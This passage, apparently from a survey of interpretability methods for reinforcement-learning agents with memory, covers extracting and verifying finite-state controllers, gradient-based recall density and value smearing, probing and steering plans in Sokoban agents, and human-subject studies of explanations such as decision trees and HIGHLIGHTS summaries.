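In Pong, the agent chose between three loops at the start of each round. Danesh and colleagues compared two almost identical frames, which differed around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate loop for each case, although a single loop wins every point. A saliency map would have highlighted the ball, and a viewer would have assumed that the agent was tracking it.

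Pruning shows what the agent needs to do to get its score, which can differ from what the network does. The original Pong agent responded to the ball's starting position, so a faithful account of it has to include the branch. Pruning also doesn't show how either version would play if the opponent behaved differently.

Observations mattered in the control tasks, which start from random positions. The CartPole machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a positive threshold, then pushes right until the pole's velocity and angle trigger a switch back. In Acrobot, where a two-part arm must swing upward, the machine applies torque one way until the lower link can rise no further, then reverses. Both strategies make sense. The LunarLander machine kept 230 decision points. Danesh and colleagues analysed many of them and found that the distance to the ground usually mattered most, but they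 found it difficult to describe the whole machine concisely. Minimising this machine also lowered its return from 205 to 147. Merging states fills in blank cells in the transition table, and a task with random starts is likely to reach some of them.

### Verifying an extracted controller

A finite machine also makes it possible to prove things about an agent with memory, as VIPER's designers did for trees that needed none. This requires a complete model of the task. Each combination of a task state $s$ and a memory state $n$ becomes one state of a larger system, which moves according to

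$T(s', n' \mid s, n) = \eta(n' \mid n, z) \sum_a \delta(a \mid n, z)\, T(s' \mid s, a)$

where $z$ is what the agent observes in $s$, $\delta$ gives the probability of each action and $\eta$ the probability of each next memory state. No choices remain open in this system, so a program called a model checker can calculate the exact chance of, say, reaching a target without a collision.

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) combines this check with quantized bottleneck insertion. In the paper's small example, the agent must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9, but three of its possible positions look the same. A controller with one memory state that always goes up succeeds a third of the time, but one with two memory states can alternate between up and down, which meets the requirement.

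When a controller fails, the model checker identifies the critical states, and the method measures how random the controller's choices are in those states. Nearly random choices suggest that the network needs more training there. Wrong choices with little randomness, such as always going up, suggest that the controller needs more memory.

Their largest task had 160,000 states, and a controller with nine memory states reached its target safely with a probability of 0.98. On a grid of 625 cells, two standard solvers ran out of memory, while the extracted controller used 16 memory states. Carr and colleagues state that their results are within 2% of the optimum. Their figures support this for most of the smallest problems, but in one maze the extracted controller's cost was 13.29, 10% higher than the best solver's 12.04.

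Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list three weaknesses of the original bottleneck. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the code, memory updates cannot be random, and the straight-through trick biases the training. Their replacement is a copying network that chooses directly among a fixed number of memory states, so the user sets the size in advance. With only three memory states, the controllers came close to the recurrent networks they copied:

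| Task | Observations | Network's value (simulated) | Controller's value (exact) | Rows in the controller's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22 | 8.86 | 8.54 | Up to 66 |
| Drone | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 | Up to 2,667 |
| Communication network | About 3,700 | −12.56 | −12.71 | Up to about 11,000 |
| Evasion | About 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | Up to about 474,000 |

A controller with only three memory states can still be hard to read. Unlike in a Moore machine, the action depends on both the memory state and the observation, so most of the policy can sit in a very long table. A model checker can handle such a table. A person could study the maze controller's 66 rows, but the evasion controller has too many.

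The proofs apply to the extracted controllers, and the figures compare values, not individual decisions. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), another paper on extraction, likewise notes that its proofs carry over to the original network only under additional conditions. The model of the world can also be inaccurate, and Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that a formal guarantee covers the model of a system, not the system itself.

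### New observations and continuous memories

An extracted table contains only what happened in the recorded runs. When the agent meets something new, the modified network still produces a code and an action, but if the code is missing from the table, the machine makes no prediction. Hudák and colleagues avoid these gaps by querying their copying network for every combination of memory state and observation. This works when the full list of observations is known, but the entries for combinations absent from the data are guesses about the original agent.

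Danesh and colleagues had a related problem when they added randomness to Atari games. Different episodes then produced mostly different states, so the machine kept growing and showed little structure. They suggest that the method may be inadequate, or that the network may store many fixed patterns and match each new observation to the nearest one. If the second explanation is right, the large machine describes the agent accurately.

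Some memories also have no natural division into states. To remember one position between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, a machine needs 50 states, and to remember two positions it needs 2,500. Hudák and colleagues measured the effect of this limit on a family of 7,056 related tasks that one policy had to handle. The gap in performance between the controller and the network grew as the network improved. When they let the copying network keep continuous memory, it matched the original network, so the restriction to a few states had caused the gap.

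Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, tried to extract a finite-state machine from an agent that holds an underwater platform in place against forces stronger than its thrusters. In 400 episodes, the agent's memory passed through 16,931 different codes. Minimisation left 114 states and 2,047 observations, which they still found nearly impossible to interpret. They then kept only the six states that appeared in at least 17 of 20 episodes: the starting state and five in which the thrusters ran at full power in all three directions. In 14 of the 20 episodes, the agent settled into a cycle among these states, apparently in time with the waves. This summarises the agent's strategy usefully but omits almost everything it remembers between the six states. Making the agent's memory discrete had also already reduced its reward by about 12%.

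Even when a small finite-state machine describes a task exactly, the agent may not have learned it. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained recurrent agents on tasks governed by a known finite-state machine whose state the agent could not see. One example is tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In counting tasks like this one, each input takes different states to different next states. For 86 of 103 machines with this property, a simple model could not reliably recover the true state from the trained agent's activations, although the same type of network could learn the state when given it directly. Most of these agents also scored badly, so a high score makes such a failure less likely. The two Tomita rules that gave Koul and colleagues trouble are also counting tasks of this kind.

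Other tasks cannot be represented by a finite-state machine. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) includes one in which the agent must produce some number of a's and then the same number of b's, with no upper limit on the count. An agent with Mamba, a newer recurrent design, earned 7.37 on this task, compared with 0.20 for an older recurrent network and 0.17 for a transformer. On a task that a finite-state machine can represent, the three did about equally well. A finite-state machine extracted from the Mamba agent on the counting task could be correct only up to some maximum count.

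A standard transformer is harder to convert this way because it has no single hidden state to pass through a bottleneck. Hudák and colleagues also used Alergia, an older algorithm that needs only recorded observations and actions. It arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges histories that are followed by statistically similar behaviour. Hudák and colleagues tested it on recurrent networks, but researchers could also apply it to a transformer. The resulting machine would describe how the agent's behaviour depends on the past, but not where the network stores information about the past.

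## Measuring and altering what an agent remembers

To find out which past observations an agent uses and where the network stores them, some researchers calculate how sensitive a decision is to each earlier observation. Others train probes, simple models that read a specific piece of information from the hidden state, and then alter that information to see whether the agent behaves differently.

### One game, two views

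Each of the ten games in POPGym Arcade, built by Wang and colleagues, has two versions with the same rules and rewards that differ only in what the agent sees. In Battleship, for example, the agent moves a cursor over a grid and fires at hidden ships. The full version marks every earlier hit and miss, while the partial version marks only the square under the cursor, so an agent that forgets where it has fired wastes shots and loses points. An agent that kept all its observations could reconstruct what the full version shows, so in principle the best possible return is the same in both versions.

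The pairs make two comparisons possible. Let $J(f,\pi,M)$ be the average return of an agent with memory $f$ and policy $\pi$ in the full version, $J(f,\pi,P)$ its return in the partial version, and $J(\pi,M)$ the return of an agent without memory in the full version. Then

$\text{observability gap} = J(f,\pi,M) - J(f,\pi,P)$

$\text{memory bias} = J(f,\pi,M) - J(\pi,M)$

The gap is what the agent loses when it has to remember instead of see. The bias is what memory does to the return when the agent has nothing to remember. It can be negative because networks with memory are harder to train, or positive because they have more parameters. Rearranging the definitions gives

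$J(f,\pi,P) = J(\pi,M) + \text{bias} - \text{gap}$

so two memory designs can earn the same return for different reasons. Wang and colleagues found such a case among the seven designs they trained, each with five random seeds. In the partial versions, a design called Gated DeltaNet had an average normalised return of 0.469 and one called MinGRU had 0.471. DeltaNet's gap was 0.090 smaller, so it made up for the missing information better, but its bias was 0.091 more negative. The two differences almost cancel, and a comparison of returns would have rated the two memories as equally good.

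The average bias was negative for every design, but results varied more between individual games. The LRU, a recurrent design with the best overall return, scored about −0.98 in the full version of Tetris, compared with −0.34 for the agent without memory. Across the other nine games, it beat the agent without memory by about 0.02 on average. These are raw returns, which are on a different scale from the normalised averages. In the hardest setting of NoisyPole, a variant of CartPole, the LRU scored 0.97 and the agent without memory 0.70, even though both had the full view.

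In Battleship and MineSweeper, a larger hidden state tended to reduce the gap, while adding memory layers beyond a certain point made the bias worse. These results help a designer choose the size of a memory, but they don't show what the memory contains.

### Tracing influence back through memory

A gradient measures how much a network's output would change in response to a very small change in its input. Wang and colleagues start from the agent's Q-values at step $n$ and calculate their gradients with respect to the pixels of an earlier observation $o_t$, working backwards through the policy and the memory:

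$\sum_{a} \left\lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(\hat{s}_n, a) \right\rVert_2^2$

Here $\hat{s}_n$ is the summary that the memory passes to the policy. Drawn as an image, these pixel gradients show which parts of an old screen still affect the agent's estimates. But one image comes from one episode, which somebody had to choose. Recall density avoids this by averaging over many episodes. For a single episode, it is

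$\delta_Q(t) = \dfrac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(\hat{s}_n,a) \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q(\hat{s}_n,a) \rVert_1}$

The numerator adds up the gradient sizes for one observation, over all its pixels and all actions. The denominator adds them up for the whole episode, so the shares sum to 1.

Take a T-maze episode of four steps, with invented gradient sizes and only the two turns as actions:

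| Step | Observation | Gradient for turning left | Gradient for turning right | Total | Recall density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cue | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Corridor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Corridor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Junction | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.40 |

If the cue vanishes after the first step, a large share for that step makes sense. If the cue stays visible, the last observation contains everything the agent needs, and the ideal densities are 0, 0, 0 and 1. In that case, 60% of the influence in the table comes from observations that the agent could ignore.

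Episodes differ in length, so Wang and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1 before they average. They also define a version that uses the gradients of the action probabilities instead of the Q-values.

### Influence from irrelevant history

In the fully visible games, the latest observation should have all the influence, and the networks had a connection that let the policy bypass the memory. Yet in every game and with every memory design, the first two-thirds of the episode had a significant influence on the final Q-values. Wang and colleagues call this "value smearing". They saw the same pattern in agents trained with PPO, and with DQN in the three games they tried. It also appeared in CartPole when they set the discount factor to zero, so that the agent had to predict only the next reward, which shows that smearing doesn't depend on having to predict distant rewards.

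Smearing doesn't necessarily do harm in ordinary play. Suppose the cue in the T-maze stays visible, and a value estimate depends half on the visible cue and half on the remembered one. The estimate is still right during ordinary play because the two always agree, but it can be wrong if they disagree.

To create such situations, Wang and colleagues took recorded episodes, added noise to a single past frame and recalculated the agent's choices. They subtracted the average Q-value over all actions from each action's Q-value, since a change that raises every Q-value equally doesn't affect the choice. One noisy frame could change the preferred action, and in CartPole it could still do so 50 and 100 steps later.

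A noisy frame looks unlike anything in training, so the fault might lie in the layers that process images. The researchers therefore also shuffled the first few frames of an episode, which changes their order but leaves each image intact. Shuffling also disturbed later choices in Battleship and MineSweeper with the LRU and in CartPole with a transformer, an effect that only the memory could have carried forward.

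These tests used recordings, so they show that the agent would choose differently but not how much reward it would lose or whether it would recover. They also don't prove that smearing causes the sensitivity. But they mean that a tree reading only the current screen could miss a mistake caused by a corrupted frame 100 steps earlier.

### What gradients can miss

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which can be quite different from the effect of a large one. Suppose an agent stores the T-maze cue as $\tanh(3) \approx 0.995$ for left and $-0.995$ for right. The slope of tanh at 3 is about 0.01, compared with 1 at zero, so slightly changing the image of the cue hardly alters the memory. The gradient for the cue is then small, but replacing the cue with its opposite would still reverse the turn. Recall density can therefore underrate a fact because the network has stored it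 as a value near 1 or $-1$, where tanh is almost flat.

Recall density also leaves out the total size of the gradients. If every number in the four-step example were a thousand times smaller, the densities would be the same, although small changes to any of the observations would hardly affect the result. A density based on Q-values also counts changes that raise all the values together without affecting which action is chosen. The version based on action probabilities avoids that problem.

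Even an accurate density shows only which time steps had influence. A density of 0.45 at the first step could mean that the agent kept the cue or some other detail of the same image. Pixel gradients can narrow this down, but a probe tests directly for a particular piece of information.

### Reading a plan from the hidden state

The most detailed work with probes concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The whole board is always visible, so the agent doesn't need to remember the past. But recurrent agents called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before they start, possibly because they use the time to build a plan in memory.

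Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for that plan. The agent's memory is laid out like the board. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates them three times per move. For each square, the researchers asked two questions:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square?
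- In which direction will the agent next push a box off it?

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct ones come from the rest of the recorded episode.

The probe calculates a score for each answer $k$,

$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$

where $g$ holds the 32 numbers for that square in one layer and $w_k$ holds the learned weights. The highest score wins. With five answers, the probe has only 160 weights, so it can hardly work out a route by itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. Most squares have the answer "never", and a probe that always gave this answer would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used macro F1, which scores each answer on both missed cases and false alarms and then averages the five scores equally.

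A control probe of the same kind, trained on the raw board, did far worse. Letting the probes also see the surrounding squares helped the control a lot but made little difference to the probes of the hidden state. So the agent stores information about a square's future mostly at the matching position in its memory.

The answers, drawn as arrows over the whole board, usually form paths that connect boxes to targets. In the paper's examples, these paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Some paths change when a route turns out to be impossible. In one example, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked its way to another box, and then switched to a longer route.

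Selected examples are weak evidence on their own, as are the patterns that experts saw in DRLViz. Bush and colleagues also measured the effect of waiting over 1,000 episodes. When they kept the agent still for five steps, the plan read from its memory better predicted what it later did. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor had two squares, but needed to wait three steps to do so when it had 14. This is consistent with a plan that spreads gradually from the far end of the corridor.

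### Sending the agent the long way round

A plan that researchers can read from memory might still be a by-product that the agent doesn't use. To test this, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In some levels, the routes were for the agent itself, and in others they were for a box. The researchers changed the memory at selected squares by adding the probe's own weights:

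$g' = g + w_k$

Adding the weights $w_k$ raises the score for answer $k$ by $w_k \cdot w_k$, which is always positive. They added the weights for "never" on the short route, and the weights for the direction that follows the long route at its start. They counted this as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

For comparison, they repeated the test with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The success rates were:

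| Layer altered | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often. For the agent's route, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five random probes, so some probes must have diverted the agent much more often than average. Perhaps any large disturbance along the short route can make the agent leave it. The trained weights were far more reliable, most clearly for the box's route in the third layer. The 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they vary less than 200 separate designs would.

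The directional change applied only to the start of the long route. The network had to produce the remaining moves itself, which makes it more likely that the researchers had changed a plan rather than just triggered a single turn.

### Harder levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another DRC agent at about the same time. The two teams had a researcher in common, so the results are not fully independent. Taufeeque and colleagues considered the handcrafted levels too easy and used a standard set of hard ones. They also made a more precise change to the memory, the smallest one that brings the probe's score up to a chosen value $\alpha$:

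$h' = h + \dfrac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at a square and $p$ is the vector of the probe's weights. Suppose $h = (-1, 2)$, $p = (3, 4)$ and $\alpha = 30$. The score $p \cdot h$ is 5, so it has to rise by 25 to reach $\alpha$. Since $\lVert p \rVert^2$ is also 25, the formula adds $p$ once, which gives $h' = (2, 6)$ and a score of 30. The researchers also set the scores for the competing directions to zero.

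They report how well each probe predicted the future (its F1 score) and how often a change to the memory altered the agent's action as intended:

| What the probe reads | F1 | Changes that worked | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
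| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for boxes correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The probe for the next box also predicted fairly well, but changes based on it rarely worked. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether changes based on it will affect the agent.

The "best case" counts a success if any of three alternative directions works. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the agent resisted pushes that would obviously have left a box stuck. This is sensible, but allowing three attempts also raises the chance of success. If each attempt works 49.3% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one will work 87% of the time. The same calculation for the agent's direction gives 20%. Both are close to the reported figures, so the best-case column adds little information beyond the averages.

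In most cases, the agent returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped intervening. They had changed only the current square, and the rest of the memory still held information that contradicted the change.

The decoded plans also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that circling gives it more time to plan. At the start of a circle, the plan predicted later moves with an F1 of 51%, compared with 68% at similar points in other episodes. The F1 then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere.

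If the agent circles to gain time, waiting should serve the same purpose. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with a wait of the same length, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels. These tests explain the circling, which looks pointless in a record of the agent's moves.

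### Plans in single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. Each of the 32 numbers stored for a square belongs to a different channel, and a channel's values across all the squares form a map of the board. In some channels, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction, such as right. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and classed 59 as "path channels", which hold parts of the plan.

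They then tested the classification by erasing what a channel had carried over from earlier steps. They set its stored value to zero and recalculated it from the previous observation alone, so the channel could respond to the board but could not store a plan for long. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the 37 others lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

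They also changed the channels' values to make the agent take a different action. These are the success rates, with the best-case figures for the 2024 probes for comparison:

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, in channels that spread it over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, in channels that mark it at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
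| 2024 probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
| 2024 probe for the agent | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the earlier probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The figures for the agent's own moves support this, but for boxes the improvement is within the margin of error. The channels with the highest scores hold only the next action, just before the network produces its output. Changing them works almost every time but reveals little about where the agent is heading.

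The network builds a plan through the connections between its channels, which extend each path square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which can travel back along a path and erase it. When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. Separate channels hold moves that are more than about ten steps away, so the plan can include two boxes that cross the same square at different times.

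The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes. It may compare their lengths, but on this account it may instead follow whichever path first connects a box to a target. If paths grow at a fixed speed, the shorter one will usually connect first, so the two explanations predict the same behaviour in ordinary play, as do the two goals in CoinRun.

The researchers separated a route's total length from its remaining distance to the target by starting an episode with two half-built routes in the agent's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the agent took the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two, it took the shorter one. This is direct evidence that total length doesn't decide the choice, though it comes from a single level.

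A second prediction concerned large boards. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards and failed on some much larger ones, where the values in its path channels faded with distance. The researchers multiplied the strength of the connections that maintain the memory by 1.2. The agent then solved one type of level at sizes up to 40 by 40, and its limit on zigzag levels rose from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on one 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop.

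Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and connections in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points. But they can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and move to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes makes it choose a different plan. Researchers also don't fully agree on whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues think its planning strongly resembles a search from both ends. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The later work found competing paths, but no sign that the agent takes their length into account.

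### Influence, decodability and causal effect

Suppose a researcher claims that a T-maze agent remembers the cue. A high recall density at the first step shows influence, meaning that small changes to that observation would affect the agent's present estimates. A probe that reads the cue from the hidden state shows decodability, meaning that the information is there. If swapping the stored cue reverses the turn, the researcher has shown a causal effect. The answers to the four questions about long-term behaviour depend on which of these the researcher has established:

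| Question | Influence | Decodability | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do next? | No answer | A prediction, if the probe reads future actions | Whether that information drives the action |
| Which past events is it using? | Which steps matter, but not what the agent kept from them | What the agent kept, but not whether it uses it | Whether it uses the fact that the researcher changed |
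| What outcome is it heading for? | No answer | A planned route, if the memory holds one | Whether the plan guides its behaviour |
| Does the account hold when the situation changes? | Only after a new calculation | Only after a new test | Yes or no, for the changes tried |

Causal tests provide the strongest evidence, but their results still need interpretation. A large enough disturbance will change almost any agent's behaviour, so Bush and colleagues needed random weights for comparison. A failed intervention may also mean that the researcher changed the wrong part of the memory. Changes based on the 2024 probe for the agent's own moves worked at most 20.7% of the time, but changes to the path channels for the same moves worked 53.2% of the time. The true effect may be larger, because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and these channels matter only when it isn't.

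Probes have a different weakness: they find only what researchers think to look for. Bush and colleagues had to guess that the agent plans in terms of squares and directions. That guess was easier in Sokoban because the agent's memory has the same layout as the board, and a plan consists of moves on the board. The memory of the agent in DRLViz is 128 numbers with no such layout, so a researcher who wanted to read its plans would first have to work out what form they might take.

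## Studies of whether people understand the agent better

A tree or a probe can describe an agent correctly and still be of little use to the reader. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give it to people and measure what they can do with it. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the choice of measure matters.

### Five outcomes

Studies with people can measure whether an explanation helps someone to:

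- predict the agent's next action
- predict whether the agent will succeed over an episode, or which of two agents will do better
- find a fault in the policy
- work with the agent on a shared task
- feel satisfied with the explanation, or trust the agent more

In the T-maze, a participant who reads a tree that leaves out the cue can predict nearly every action of an agent with memory, but will expect the agent to fail in half of all episodes, even though it never fails.

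To find a fault, a person has to predict what the agent will do and also recognise that the behaviour is bad. A reader could predict every move of the Pong tree that follows the opponent's paddle without noticing that following it is a mistake, because it does no harm in the ordinary game. In shared tasks, an explanation can improve a person's predictions but still slow the team down, because reading it takes time and attention. Satisfaction depends partly on how easy an explanation is to read, which is little indication of whether it is complete.

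None of the studies below measured how well people found faults in an agent. The evidence that these tools help people do this still comes from case studies, such as one where DynamicsExplorer showed that a ball overshot its gate from one starting position.

### The claim that trees are easier than networks

Ringer and Tokic write that "human-subject studies" have consistently found decision trees more interpretable than neural policies. They cite Freitas (2014), a position paper on comprehensible classification models according to its title, and Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay about what "interpretability" means. Neither work is an experiment in which people read the policies of reinforcement learning agents, though a position paper can discuss other people's experiments.

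*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* discusses a 2019 method that trains tree policies directly, and objects that the work includes no experiments with people, so nobody can tell how much more interpretable its trees are.

Silva and colleagues compared three versions of a CartPole policy in an online study with 15 participants: a decision tree, a rule list (a chain of tests tried in order until one gives an action) and a small network. For each version, every participant worked out by hand what the agent would do in five states, then rated how understandable and usable the version was.

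The tree and the rule list both got higher ratings than the network (p < 0.0001 for each). After setting aside differences between participants, the type of policy accounted for about 58% of the remaining variation in ratings, a large effect. Participants were also faster with the tree and the list. The order of the three versions by time was similar across participants, scoring 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every participant's times gave the same order.

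If anything, the comparison favoured the network, because the researchers had simplified its weights to make the arithmetic manageable. When participants later saw the unsimplified network, they consistently said they would have given up on it, even though it had no hidden layers and was about as simple as a network can be.

The study supports the claim only for working out a single action in one small task. Silva and colleagues report ratings and times but not how many predictions were right, and they didn't ask participants whether the cart would keep the pole up. The researchers trained each of the three versions on the task as a separate policy, so the study compares forms of policy and doesn't test whether a tree helps people understand a network.

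### Trees, text and programs

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a larger study, with 231 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants were shown a simulated car on a motorway, and each received the same driving policy in one of four forms: a tree, a written description, a simplified description with indented lines, or a short program of if-else statements.

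Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four clips of eight seconds each and chose the car's next set of actions from five options. Afterwards they did the same kind of task with the explanation in front of them. The researchers combined correctness and confidence into a score:

$\text{score} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{2n}\delta_{2n} - \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{1n}\delta_{1n}$

Here $c$ is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and $\delta$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first subscript is 1 for the round without the explanation and 2 for the round with it. Someone who gets two of four questions right in the first round, with a confidence of 0.6 on each, has a total of 0. If they then get three of four right in the second round, with a confidence of 0.8 on each, that round's total is 1.6. Their score is the difference, 1.6. Scores can range from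 −8 to 8.

In the researchers' regression, people with the tree answered 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than people with the plain description, and 1.3 more than people with the simplified description. On the combined score, people with the tree scored 2.5 points higher than people with the simplified description, and people with the program scored 1.4 points higher.

Participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than either the tree or the program, though their predictions were worst with it. However, people with little experience of computing predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree (p < 0.001). The program's tests could express the same logic as the tree, but the program put off some people who had never programmed. One of them said that it made them "second guess" their first choice.

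The opening video had a smaller effect. The car reached the finish line in half of the versions and crashed in the other half, although the policy was the same. People who saw the car succeed had a more favourable attitude to the explanation, but their predictions were no better.

### Building a house with an agent

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested explanations in the block-building game Minecraft, where a person and a computer-controlled partner work together on a house made of 89 objects. The partner gathers materials and makes some of the parts, but only the person can build. Two decision trees with four leaves each control the partner. One infers what the person is doing, and the other picks the partner's action.

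The researchers compared three displays, each of which included a view of the partner's screen. The first gave no explanation, the second added a short status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the third added the trees with the active path highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted them with questions:

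| What the questions covered | Status phrase compared with no explanation | Tree compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The current situation | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| How the partner decides | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| What the partner will do next, or would do in a changed situation | No significant difference | Better (p < 0.05) |

Only the tree helped people look ahead, though the effect was modest. The type of display accounted for about 8% of the variation in those scores, again setting aside differences between participants.

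The second experiment measured teamwork. Thirty other people, all with at least 20 hours of experience in Minecraft, built the house three times, once with each display. The researchers told them they were playing with three different partners, but the program was the same each time. The researchers also timed each person building the house alone. These times fell into two clusters, and the researchers called the 17 people in one cluster "experts" and the 13 in the other "novices".

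Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the tree (p < 0.05 for both comparisons). The tree gave them no significant benefit over no explanation. Experts took longer with an explanation than without one (p < 0.05), and longer still if the display included the partner's inference about them as well as its choice of action. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative partner, so the display mostly distracted them.

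The tree best supported prediction in the first experiment but made experts slower in the second. People in both groups still rated the partner that displayed it as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate than the partner with no explanation.

The result for experts and novices needs to be replicated. The researchers divided the participants only after finding the two clusters in their data, the groups were small, and everyone was between 18 and 23 years old. Even the novices had some experience, since people who had never played could not take part.

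### Choosing an agent from selected clips

HIGHLIGHTS shows people clips of the agent acting around important states instead of describing its rules. The version that Amir and Amir (2018) tested on a Pacman game ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each. Each clip continued for ten steps after the important state so that viewers could see what happened.

The most important moments can all look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary. Suppose a summary holds two escapes from ghosts, with importance 0.9 and 0.8, and one approach to a power pellet, with importance 0.3. If a new escape has importance 0.85 and most resembles the 0.8 escape, the basic method would drop the approach to the power pellet, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would replace the 0.8 escape.

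Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants saw clips of two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose which one should play for them. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. This task comes closer than the tree studies to measuring whether people can predict an agent's success over an episode.

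The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct choice under two conditions. If people choose correctly half the time with one kind of clip, an odds ratio of 2.38 means they do so about 70% of the time with the other.

| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against the first clips recorded | 40 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.38 |
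| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 48 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, for the two weakest agents | 48 | 4.2 |

The first figure is very large in large part because the opening clips were a poor comparison. They were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. Participants often described the best agent as reckless, and Amir and Amir think it took more risks early in the game. Random clips are a fairer comparison, and the advantage over them held up in the second experiment.

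In the second experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it left out. The clips also don't show how common an event is. If Pacman gets eaten in one clip, a viewer can't tell whether this happens in every game or in one game out of 50.

*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike at the important moments even if one is far better overall, so summaries of those moments would look the same. Its method instead shows moments where the two agents disagree. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, combined a contrastive form of highlights with reward decomposition, which splits the expected return into its sources. People understood the agent's preferences significantly better with both than with either alone.

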